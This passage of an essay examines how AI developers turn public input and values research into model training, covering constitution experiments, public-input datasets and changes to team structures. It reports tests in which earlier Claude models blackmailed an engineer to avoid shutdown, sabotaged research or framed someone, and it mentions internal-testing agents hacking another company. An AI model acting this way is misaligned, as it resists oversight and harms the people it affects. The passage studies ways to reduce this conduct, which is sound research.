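Polis also sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. To choose statements that both groups liked, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. For two groups, it is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees:

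GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Group A was nearly twice as large as group B. Suppose 95% of group A and 50% of group B agreed with a statement. About 79% of all participants would agree with it, but its score would be only 0.475. If 86% of each group agreed with a second statement, its score would be 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

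Either group could block a statement that the other strongly supported, so the process was only partly what *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as a kind of majority rule. People too few or too scattered to form their own group had no such protection. The constitution does include a principle about being accessible and flexible toward people with disabilities, but it got there because most other participants supported it.

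Participants generally agreed with each other more than one might expect from American politics. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points.

### How the two models compared

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the "standard" constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. About half the ideas appeared in both texts. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

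| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Rating on harm | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's principles therefore did not measurably reduce the model's abilities. The last two rows show Elo scores, as in chess, based on the choices of people who chatted with two models at once. A gap of 22 points means that raters would pick one model over the other about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the row with the 22-point gap "harmlessness" in their text, which would favor the standard model, and "harmfulness" in their table, which would favor the public one. The gap is so small that this discrepancy hardly matters.

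The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models would rely on stereotypes when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age and race, with an especially large improvement on disability. That fits the principle about accessibility and another favoring answers that are "as unbiased and objective as possible".

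The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public model, whose rules Americans had helped write, resembled every group less than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. It declined to give an opinion more often, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot to share their opinions, so resemblance to the public is not a good measure of whether a developer has followed the public's wishes.

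The models also responded differently to some individual questions. When a user asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, the public model explained the evidence for the landing and the standard model refused to answer. These examples are less reliable than the scores because two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions.

More seriously, nobody measured whether either model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had still not studied how closely models trained this way follow individual principles. The lower bias scores show that the constitution's text affected the model, but some of the public's principles may have had no effect.

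### Decisions between the vote and the training run

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about the choices they made. Several of these choices affected what the public could ask for, even though they look like data cleaning.

The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything, which was sensible at the time. But developers now give models email accounts and other tools, so whether a model should report a crime has become a practical question, and the researchers had discarded the public's views on it. Companies should probably keep a list of the statements they remove as technically impossible and review it when the technology changes.

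A technical concern also determined the size of the public constitution. The researchers thought training was more likely to work if the public and standard constitutions had a similar length and density. The standard one contained 95 distinct ideas, so they added the public's most popular statements until they also had 95. The cutoff of 0.723 is only a result of stopping at 95. If the standard constitution had been shorter, they would have left out some of the public's principles.

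They then merged statements that expressed the same idea, so that no idea would get extra weight just because several people had thought of it. Anthropic's text had not been condensed this way, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. Training draws principles at random, so repeated ideas have more influence. The two models may therefore differ partly because of this repetition rather than because of what the public wanted.

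Finally, the researchers reworded every statement to suit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as few words as possible, but the new wording slightly changes the meaning. When a person says that an AI should never do something, they are setting a limit. A model that picks the better of two answers is only ranking them, and both could be over that limit.

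Two other choices limited what the experiment could show. Both models trained on the same collection of harmful prompts, which gave them few chances to practice being accessible or balanced. The researchers also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict. The restaurant investor's problem is exactly such a conflict, so the vote would not have resolved it.

I doubt anyone could have avoided choices like these. Repeated statements get more weight in training, which someone who understood only the survey could not have known. An engineer who saw only the final list could not have known which ideas the researchers had removed. The team could notice both because the same paper covers every step from recruitment to testing.

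### OpenAI asks the public about its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI showed people answers and worked out which changes to its Model Spec their reactions implied, rather than asking them to write principles (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

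Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

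The 80% figure does not show that participants approved of the Model Spec, because they never read it. OpenAI also acknowledges that a different model might have interpreted the Spec differently. GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preferences, so its judgments may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the text.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and checked whether the wording brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against the reasons people had given. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated search missed. But OpenAI expects the researcher-led method to work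 less well as the number of participants grows, because a researcher cannot read the views of a million people.

The proposals then went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives details of three:

| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
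| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: the text now allows it whatever the politician, party or campaign, if it does not exploit the traits of a person or group to manipulate them |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Postponed until the company has done more work on safeguards |

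OpenAI had a fair reason to overrule the participants on tailored political content. The participants saw one conversation at a time, and one persuasive letter does little harm. The danger comes from sending a different letter to each of ten million voters, and nobody can see that danger from a single example. If OpenAI is right about the risk, values staff who only passed on the participants' rankings would have recommended the wrong policy.

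OpenAI also kept the final say and was less likely to adopt changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. It never asked participants whether the final wording was what they meant, and it concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. The study did not include any discussion, whereas Leike's proposal for simulated deliberation would have let participants discuss the trade-offs first.

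OpenAI's process ended with changes to a document. Unlike Huang and colleagues, OpenAI did not train a pair of models to test the effect of the changes.

### From opinions to a scoring rule

Five months later, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same participants' responses to produce a dataset closer to what a training team needs. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts with around 15,000 criteria.

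The criteria are specific. In one case, a manager believes women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype and mention the benefits of women in leadership. Other criteria conflicted. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to explain the Islamic context.

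OpenAI's team therefore made two versions. The full version keeps the disagreements and has about 15 criteria per prompt. For the core version, the team used a language model and human review to merge similar criteria and select up to four that were popular and compatible. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version tends to reflect the dominant views among the participants.

To score an answer with the full version, the researchers add up the criteria it meets, weighting each by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If the averages are equal, a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one rated by a single person. Participants' new criteria were rated only by the person who wrote them, so the formula gives more weight to the researchers' own criteria. There is a good case for this, since one person's rating is weak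 evidence. But the size of the difference depends on which root the researchers chose, and a square root would have made the ratio in this example four to one.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the participants' combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. The four core criteria did as well as the full set.

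These scores help identify where a model departs from what many people want, but 60% would be a weak basis for deciding what to tell any one person. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a higher score is not always better, because the criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. They used the scores to compare finished models, not to train one. Training a model to increase its scores would be the obvious next step, but the model might then learn to satisfy the four criteria while ignoring everything else.

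### From Claude's conversations back to specifications

People who write specifications can also learn from how deployed models behave. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from February 2025. About 308,000 of them called for some judgment and not just facts. A language model then identified 3,307 values expressed in Claude's answers. Some, such as transparency, came up in all kinds of conversation, while others depended on the subject. For example, Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events.

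That October, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used this catalogue in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They paired values from it and had models write more than 300,000 requests in which no answer could fully serve both values. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favored each value. The models differed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

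Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies want different things, so the more useful test compared five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. In the cases where these models disagreed most, frequent violations of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common. In some of these cases, clauses contradicted each other, as when assuming that a user has good intentions conflicted with preventing harm. In others, the text was too vague to settle the question, and even the three models that graded compliance agreed only moderately about what it required.

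Specification writers can use this method to find weak passages easily, without knowing the right answer to a dilemma in advance. They can look for requests on which models trained on the same text disagree, then read the clauses that apply. If five models gave the restaurant investor five different levels of encouragement, the writers would know they need to clarify how "supportive" and "honest" apply to cases like his.

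The catalogue lists only values that Claude has already expressed, so the requests would not test for a value that Claude never showed. The public's statements from the Polis vote could help supply the missing values.

This is one of the few published cases where a technical test directly used a result from values work. The catalogue was easy to reuse because it was a list of short labels rather than an essay about Claude's character. Esin Durmus's work on both studies probably also helped.

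### Do reasons work better than examples?

Values staff can give trainers approved answers, rules, or an explanation of why the answers are right. Experiments can help decide which of these trainers should use, but according to *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), developers have "largely" settled the question "through philosophical argument".

In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith say they expect a model that understands the reasons for a few rules to cope better with new situations than one that has learned rules as unexplained constraints. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings, even when that would not help the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user, and act that way in other situations.

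Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with cheese. They first trained two copies of a small model on large sets of artificial documents, each set about a different specification. One specification attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The copy trained on the affordability specification went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

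The examples were identical, so they could not have determined which value the model learned. This is a serious problem for a values team that hands over only approved answers. An answer that gently warns the restaurant investor could reflect care for him, dislike of risk, or disapproval of restaurants.

Anthropic had a more urgent reason to study the question. In fictional test scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of preventing this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

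| Training material | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much material | About 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face ethical dilemmas | Similar, with 1/28 of the material |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the right behavior in nearly the same situation as the test. The researchers got the explanations in the third row by giving the model a short paragraph of instructions while it wrote the examples, then deleting the paragraph before training. The most successful paragraph described an AI that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans.

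The better examples contained more reasoning, but they also contained more of those particular values, so some of the improvement may come from the values rather than the reasoning. It would help to compare explanations of the same behavior that appeal to different reasons, as Li and colleagues did with cheese.

The advice in the last row is the most encouraging result. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model helped the user think it through. The model had nothing at stake itself, yet training on them improved its behavior in tests where it did. Claude wrote the advice with the constitution in view and then revised each answer against the relevant section. When the researchers left out that revision, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%, almost its original level. Trainers therefore could not have replaced the constitution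 with a general request for thoughtful answers.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the reduction persisted through later reinforcement learning. One odd failure was that the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as if part of the training had taught them facts about a character rather than how to behave.

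According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, which Opus 4 failed up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence because it was trained on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5, also trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than later models did.

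### Reasons against more detailed rules

A developer that dislikes long explanations could write more rules instead, and Li and colleagues tested this alternative too. They wrote one specification with five bare rules, one that also explained the reasons for the rules, and one that split the rules into many detailed ones. The last two were the same length, and all three used the same amount of training material.

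The two longer specifications, one with detailed rules and one with explanations, both led to less misbehavior than the bare rules. Explanations were better at preventing one kind of failure, in which a model twists a safety rule into an excuse for doing harm. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. In another, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Earlier research cited in *C3AI* also found detail useful, since a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behavior.

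Training on documents about a specification was not enough on its own. Combining the documents with examples of good behavior worked best, reducing misbehavior from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on examples with written reasoning, in the style of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, reduced it to just 48% and 14%. With much more training data, the second model did about as well from such examples alone. Explaining the specification may therefore mainly reduce the amount of training data needed, at least on tests this easy.

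These experiments favor Askell and Carlsmith's view over unexplained rules and put it roughly level with detailed rules. Nearly all the evidence concerns dramatic misconduct by AI agents. None of the studies measured whether explanations also help a model be honest without being unkind, though it would be reasonable to expect that they do. Blackmail is also easy to recognize, but to judge whether a model has flattered the investor, the two groups would first have to agree on what counts as flattery.

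### Connected and separate teams

In all these experiments, researchers changed a text, a set of examples or a training method, but not how people worked together. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether teams that work together produce better models than separate teams. It is also hard to answer this by comparing the published projects, because most of them already involved contact between teams. The paper on the public constitution had authors from both organizations, and Askell co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*.

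Such an experiment seems feasible. A company or university could recruit perhaps 20 pairs of small teams and give each pair the same public statements, the same small model and the same budget. In half the pairs, the values team would give the technical team a finished document and answer no questions. In the other half, the two teams could talk throughout. People from the same population that supplied the statements would then judge the models' answers without knowing which pairs had been allowed to talk.

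The organizers would also have to count the hours spent in meetings, because the separate teams could have used that time to write better documents or run more training. Li and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the cost of an experiment with models that size would be salaries. The hardest part might be finding enough people for the values teams. The experiment would also be a poor substitute for studying a company where a philosopher and an engineer have argued about the same model for years, because its participants would be strangers who work together for only a few weeks.

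## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have arranged their teams

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have for years divided values research and technical alignment research among philosophers, social scientists and engineers. Each company has given some values work to particular teams or people, and has since moved, renamed or closed some of those teams.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind, which Google acquired in 2014, opened a unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017. It began with about eight employees and six unpaid outside fellows. The unit studied topics including fairness, the economic effects of AI, and the values AI should follow. DeepMind's technical safety researchers worked in a separate team. The company no longer uses the unit's name, but its staff still publish research on ethics.

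Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that values and technique are not fully independent, was for some time almost the only philosopher at a leading AI developer, though Askell was at OpenAI by 2019. Gabriel went on to lead Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team. The name fits his view that the moral and technical questions belong on one agenda, but it doesn't show how often his colleagues work with the people who train Gemini, Google's main family of models.

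Google DeepMind hired more philosophers in 2026. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, Henry Shevlin was to start in May with the job title "Philosopher" and work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. Shevlin kept a part-time teaching and research post at Cambridge. The company also hired Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the comparison of 3,555 ethics and safety papers and is one of the main critics of a clean division between the two fields.

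| Team or post | Dates | Task | Known link to technical alignment | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | From October 2017 | AI's effects on society, and the values it should follow | Separate from the technical safety team | Name no longer in use |
| Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team | Later; led by Gabriel | Ethics and the choice of values | Treats alignment as partly a moral question | No closure announced |
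| "Philosopher" post | From May 2026 | Consciousness, relationships with AI, AGI readiness | None announced | Shevlin appointed |
| DeepMind Institute | Publishing in 2026 | Essays on a world with AGI | Publishes technical safety researchers | Active |

A growing number of AI labs are hiring philosophers, according to *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, a segment for the American broadcaster NPR (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026). This is evidence of demand, but philosophers can do very different jobs. Someone who studies whether machines could be conscious may never see a grading rubric. Shevlin's second subject is closer to the restaurant case, because a man who treats a chatbot as a friend may want encouragement from it. Even so, a finding about such relationships would affect Gemini only if somebody turned it into training data or a test.

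Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the DeepMind Institute, a publishing platform. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on technical safety, used it to argue that developers should keep an AI's written reasoning readable so that people can watch for scheming and deception. The philosopher Stephen Cave contributed an essay on which changes to society people should want from AGI. Other essays cover economic policy and the testing of advanced models.

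The site therefore publishes the two kinds of work side by side, which few academic venues do. But Shah and Dragan did not have to reach agreement with Cave, who wrote a separate essay. The institute also presents its essays as their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. The institute may well start conversations between the groups, but publishing an essay does not commit anyone at Google to training a model differently.

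### OpenAI's many alignment teams

OpenAI has used the word "alignment" for several teams with different jobs. Its Superalignment team started in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI asked at the time how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans "follow human intent", according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Creates AI Safety Committee After Criticism*. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

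That question is close to Christiano's narrow definition of alignment. Accounts from the time often made the team's task sound broader. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article about the company's safety groups, said the team had to make hypothetical superintelligent systems "adhere to values that benefit humans". Salib's *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), a critical article written after the team closed, described its job as making sure that OpenAI's products did not destroy humanity. If an operator intended something terrible, a system could follow that intent and fail both of these broader tests.

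OpenAI did not set the team up to choose values, although Leike cared about that broader question and had published a proposal for simulating public deliberation four months before the team started. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company closed the team. Leike then joined Anthropic to work on alignment.

OpenAI gave the job of collecting public views to a different group, the Collective Alignment team, which it announced in January 2024. The team followed a program that had given $100,000 each to ten outside projects on democratic input. Its researchers and engineers were also meant to build the public's views into the company's models. Of OpenAI's teams with "alignment" in the name, this was the one most clearly meant to bring values work into technical work. The team's name also appears in the title of OpenAI's 2025 study of public reactions to the Model Spec.

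| Team or post | Dates | Task | Known link to technical alignment | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Make systems much smarter than people follow human intent | It was a technical alignment team | Closed when its leaders resigned |
| Collective Alignment | From January 2024 | Gather public views and build them into models | Direct: public views led to changes in the Model Spec | No closure announced |
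| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Explain and promote the company's mission | None announced | About seven people moved to other teams |
| AI ethics lead | August 2025 to July 2026 | Ethics of model development, human interaction with AI, machine consciousness | Advice on model development | Left without a replacement |
| Preparedness | From 2023 | Assess catastrophic risks and ways to contain them | Tests of models and safeguards | Reportedly split up in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |

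### What Mission Alignment did

In February 2026, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. According to Platformer, OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

TechCrunch's article on the same news, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026, reposted copy), described the group as OpenAI's "internal unit dedicated to working on alignment". In support, Ropek cited a job advertisement for researchers who would develop ways to make AI "robustly follow human intent", including in high-stakes situations. A reader would conclude from this that OpenAI had just closed its technical alignment research.

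Platformer's description is right. In a statement quoted by the news site Data Phoenix, OpenAI called Mission Alignment "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". Early in 2025, while Mission Alignment existed, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described separate research teams for safety and alignment. Those teams remained after Mission Alignment ended. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization.

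TechCrunch seems to have changed its own account. Ftrain, the writer Paul Ford's website, quotes the article at the same TechCrunch URL as calling the group "a team that was designed to communicate the company's mission". The most likely explanation is that Ropek first confused the group with the alignment research team and TechCrunch then corrected the article, though it is unclear from the two copies which came first. The job advertisement was genuine but was for a different team.

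Data Phoenix adds that Mission Alignment was supposed to ensure that internal operations were consistent with the company's mission. That is a more serious task than publicity, but it still concerns the conduct of the company and not the training of a model. OpenAI's uses of the word become easier to follow if one asks what each team was supposed to align, and with what:

| Team | What it was supposed to align | With what |
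|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Future systems much smarter than people | Human intent |
| Alignment research | AI systems, including in adversarial or high-stakes situations | Human intent and human values |
| Collective Alignment | The behavior of OpenAI's models | The views of the public |
| Mission Alignment | The company and its employees | OpenAI's mission |

The confusion affects how outsiders judge OpenAI. Data Phoenix counted Mission Alignment as the second "mission-focused" team that the company had dissolved, after Superalignment. Superalignment, closed in 2024, was a technical research group, while Mission Alignment, closed in 2026, was a small support function, so only the first closure was a cut to alignment research. Neither closure removed the group that studied public views.

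The shared name could also mislead people inside a company. A values researcher who wants to know whether the restaurant investor's model has learned to put honesty before encouragement might go to the wrong "alignment team". One of the three could examine the training, but the others could only tell her what the public thinks or explain the company's mission.

### Who does values work at OpenAI now

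Chloé Bakalar, formerly chief ethicist at Meta, joined OpenAI in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. The Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cites a person familiar with the role who said that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that nobody had replaced her. She worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness.

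An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into their models. Bakalar had made the same argument herself, telling a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that there should never be only one person "who serves as the moral centre of an AI developer". The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI could also be using it as an excuse for not filling the post.

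Bakalar is right that a single ethicist cannot review everything a large developer does. Relying on one person to connect teams also means the connection ends when that person leaves, as happened here. But her objection was to a company that leaves ethics to one person. If nobody has the role and everyone is responsible for the supportiveness rubric, each team can reasonably assume that another team has checked it. Somebody still needs time set aside for the question and permission to take it to the people who train the model.

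Other technology companies had already reduced their central ethics teams. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

OpenAI continued its values work after Bakalar left, revising the Model Spec the following month. Dozens of employees have contributed to that document, so values work seems to fall mainly to people who work on model behavior, safety and policy, and to researchers who study public input, few of whom would be listed under "ethics" on an organization chart.

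OpenAI has lost some of the people who understood these projects best. Zoë Hitzig, the first-named author of the dataset that turned public reactions into scoring criteria, resigned in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig spent two years helping shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, and left because the company introduced advertising in ChatGPT. The dataset's documentation explains how the team merged and weighted people's criteria. But someone who worked on it would also know about the versions the team tried and dropped, and a trainer might want to ask about those before using the scores.

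More people left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left a few weeks before the company confirmed that its AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face during internal testing. Achiam also left, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. The Financial Times described these departures as coming amid growing concern about safety, while one of Axios' sources called the wider set of executive departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. It is unclear from either description who took over the unfinished work.

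### Safety moves into research

OpenAI also changed whom its safety staff report to. According to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the company merged safety and research in July 2026 under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In a memo about the change, Chen wrote that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models at a "much faster cadence" and releasing them in much shorter cycles.

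If a safety researcher and a trainer disagree about a reward signal, Glaese, as their shared manager, can settle the matter without waiting for two departments to negotiate. But the same line of management is now responsible for both the speed of research and the objections that would slow it down. Values staff who want to delay a model face the same difficulty, and no vice president's job title mentions values.

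A similar dispute arose over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, so they disagree largely over whether the result still counts as a team.

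The Next Web makes a good argument for spreading such work across teams. Warnings filed with a central risk team can go ignored, while specialists who sit with the engineers can raise a problem in time to fix it. The same argument supports placing ethicists in technical teams. But the article points out that no single team now sees all the risks. One specialist might notice that a model flatters investors, and another that it remembers those investors' family quarrels, without either seeing how the two could combine.

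### Whether values staff review releases

OpenAI's pre-release reviews are a good place to look for values staff, because findings raised there can still change what the company releases. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it handles a model from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the process in detail.

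A model at OpenAI passes through three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test it in an isolated environment. Next, employees use it for ordinary work, and it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Finally, OpenAI offers it to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to evaluate both the model and its safeguards.

OpenAI tests a model more broadly as it nears public release. Before employees can use the model, staff check for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replay records of past work with OpenAI's coding tool to measure the model's general tendencies. Before a public release, they run more alignment and safety tests, attack the model with automated tools and publish the results. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

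日本時事新聞 describes alignment as making a model behave as its developers intend. A reviewer using that definition would check whether the model follows the rules for supportiveness and honesty, but not whether following those rules produces good advice for the restaurant investor. Someone could still raise the second question if the tests included cases like his and they noticed that an answer that followed the rules was bad advice. OpenAI tests compliance with the Model Spec, but 日本時事新聞 does not mention those tests among the conditions for release.

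Staff who do values work could also take part through the Safety Advisory Group, which may examine decisions at each stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal group of leaders from different functions. It does not name the members, so an expert on model behavior could be one of them. The group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A philosopher in the group could therefore object to a release but not stop it.

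Some of the risks under review require judgments about values. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 includes harmful manipulation, which reviewers cannot assess without deciding which ways of influencing a person are acceptable. For example, a model that uses an investor's affection for his brother-in-law to frighten him away from a deal might save him money and still be manipulating him.

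The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Both are technical researchers, which suits the committee's official task of overseeing safety and security practices across OpenAI. Christiano's best-known definition of alignment sets aside the problem of working out what is right, although he never said that a company could ignore that problem. Such a committee would naturally ask whether a model had escaped its controls before asking whether it was too eager to please.

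There is no public evidence that anyone takes part in these reviews to represent values work. Some participants have probably done such work under another title, since many employees have contributed to the Model Spec. Their experience would help, but participants who are there to judge cyberattacks or deception may not have time to raise a concern about flattery.

OpenAI's disclosure rules let any employee propose that the company publish an account of a safety incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An employee could use this process after a model had behaved badly. It would be harder to use for a specification that worked as written but rested on a poor judgment, because there might be no incident to report.

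### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team mainly studies how the company's model affects people. Its leader, Deep Ganguli, was previously research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In a profile for The Verge, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field (2025) traces Ganguli's concern about language models to the publication of GPT-3 in May 2020.

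In December 2025, nine of Anthropic's more than 2,000 employees were on the team, according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*. Their job was to investigate and publish "inconvenient truths" about how people use AI and how it affects their mental health, the labor market and elections. Ganguli shares these findings with both Anthropic's leadership and the public.

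According to The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, no direct counterpart to this team existed at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. Competitors did do other kinds of values work. Gabriel's group studies moral questions, and OpenAI had a team for public input, but neither had the job of publishing awkward facts about its own company's product.

The team has also done work that technical staff could use. Saffron Huang, one of its research scientists, was the first-named author of both the experiment with a public constitution and the catalogue of values that Claude expresses. Huang and her colleagues can write the software that sorts hundreds of thousands of conversations, so they can begin a study without an alignment team's help, although they still need trainers to act on the result.

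Anthropic's Societal Impacts team used to list among its research questions which values AI models should hold and how they should act when values conflict. The restaurant investor's message raises that question. By November 2026, Anthropic instead described the team as studying whether using Claude changes people's thinking, work and relationships. Anthropic uses the results to adjust the model's behavior, create new tests and improve products. Anthropic's page about the team also highlights a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it.

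Companies often rewrite their web pages, so the new wording may not reflect a decision to drop the old question, but it does fit the team's best-known results. A catalogue of the values in Claude's answers does not establish whether those values are right. Similarly, 81,000 users can describe their hopes without choosing a rule for when those hopes conflict. All of them already use Claude, and people who avoid it might answer differently.

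### The move into the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic placed Societal Impacts in a new Anthropic Institute, together with its Economic Research team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute as head of public benefit. The institute's announcement included the questions of what "values" AI systems express and "how will society help companies determine what the appropriate values are". The second question is about choosing values as well as measuring them, but it describes a choice made with society's help rather than one assigned to a research team.

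| Team | Dates | Task | Known link to technical alignment | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal Impacts | Nine people in December 2025 | Study how AI affects people | Findings feed into tests and changes to Claude | In the Anthropic Institute since March 2026 |
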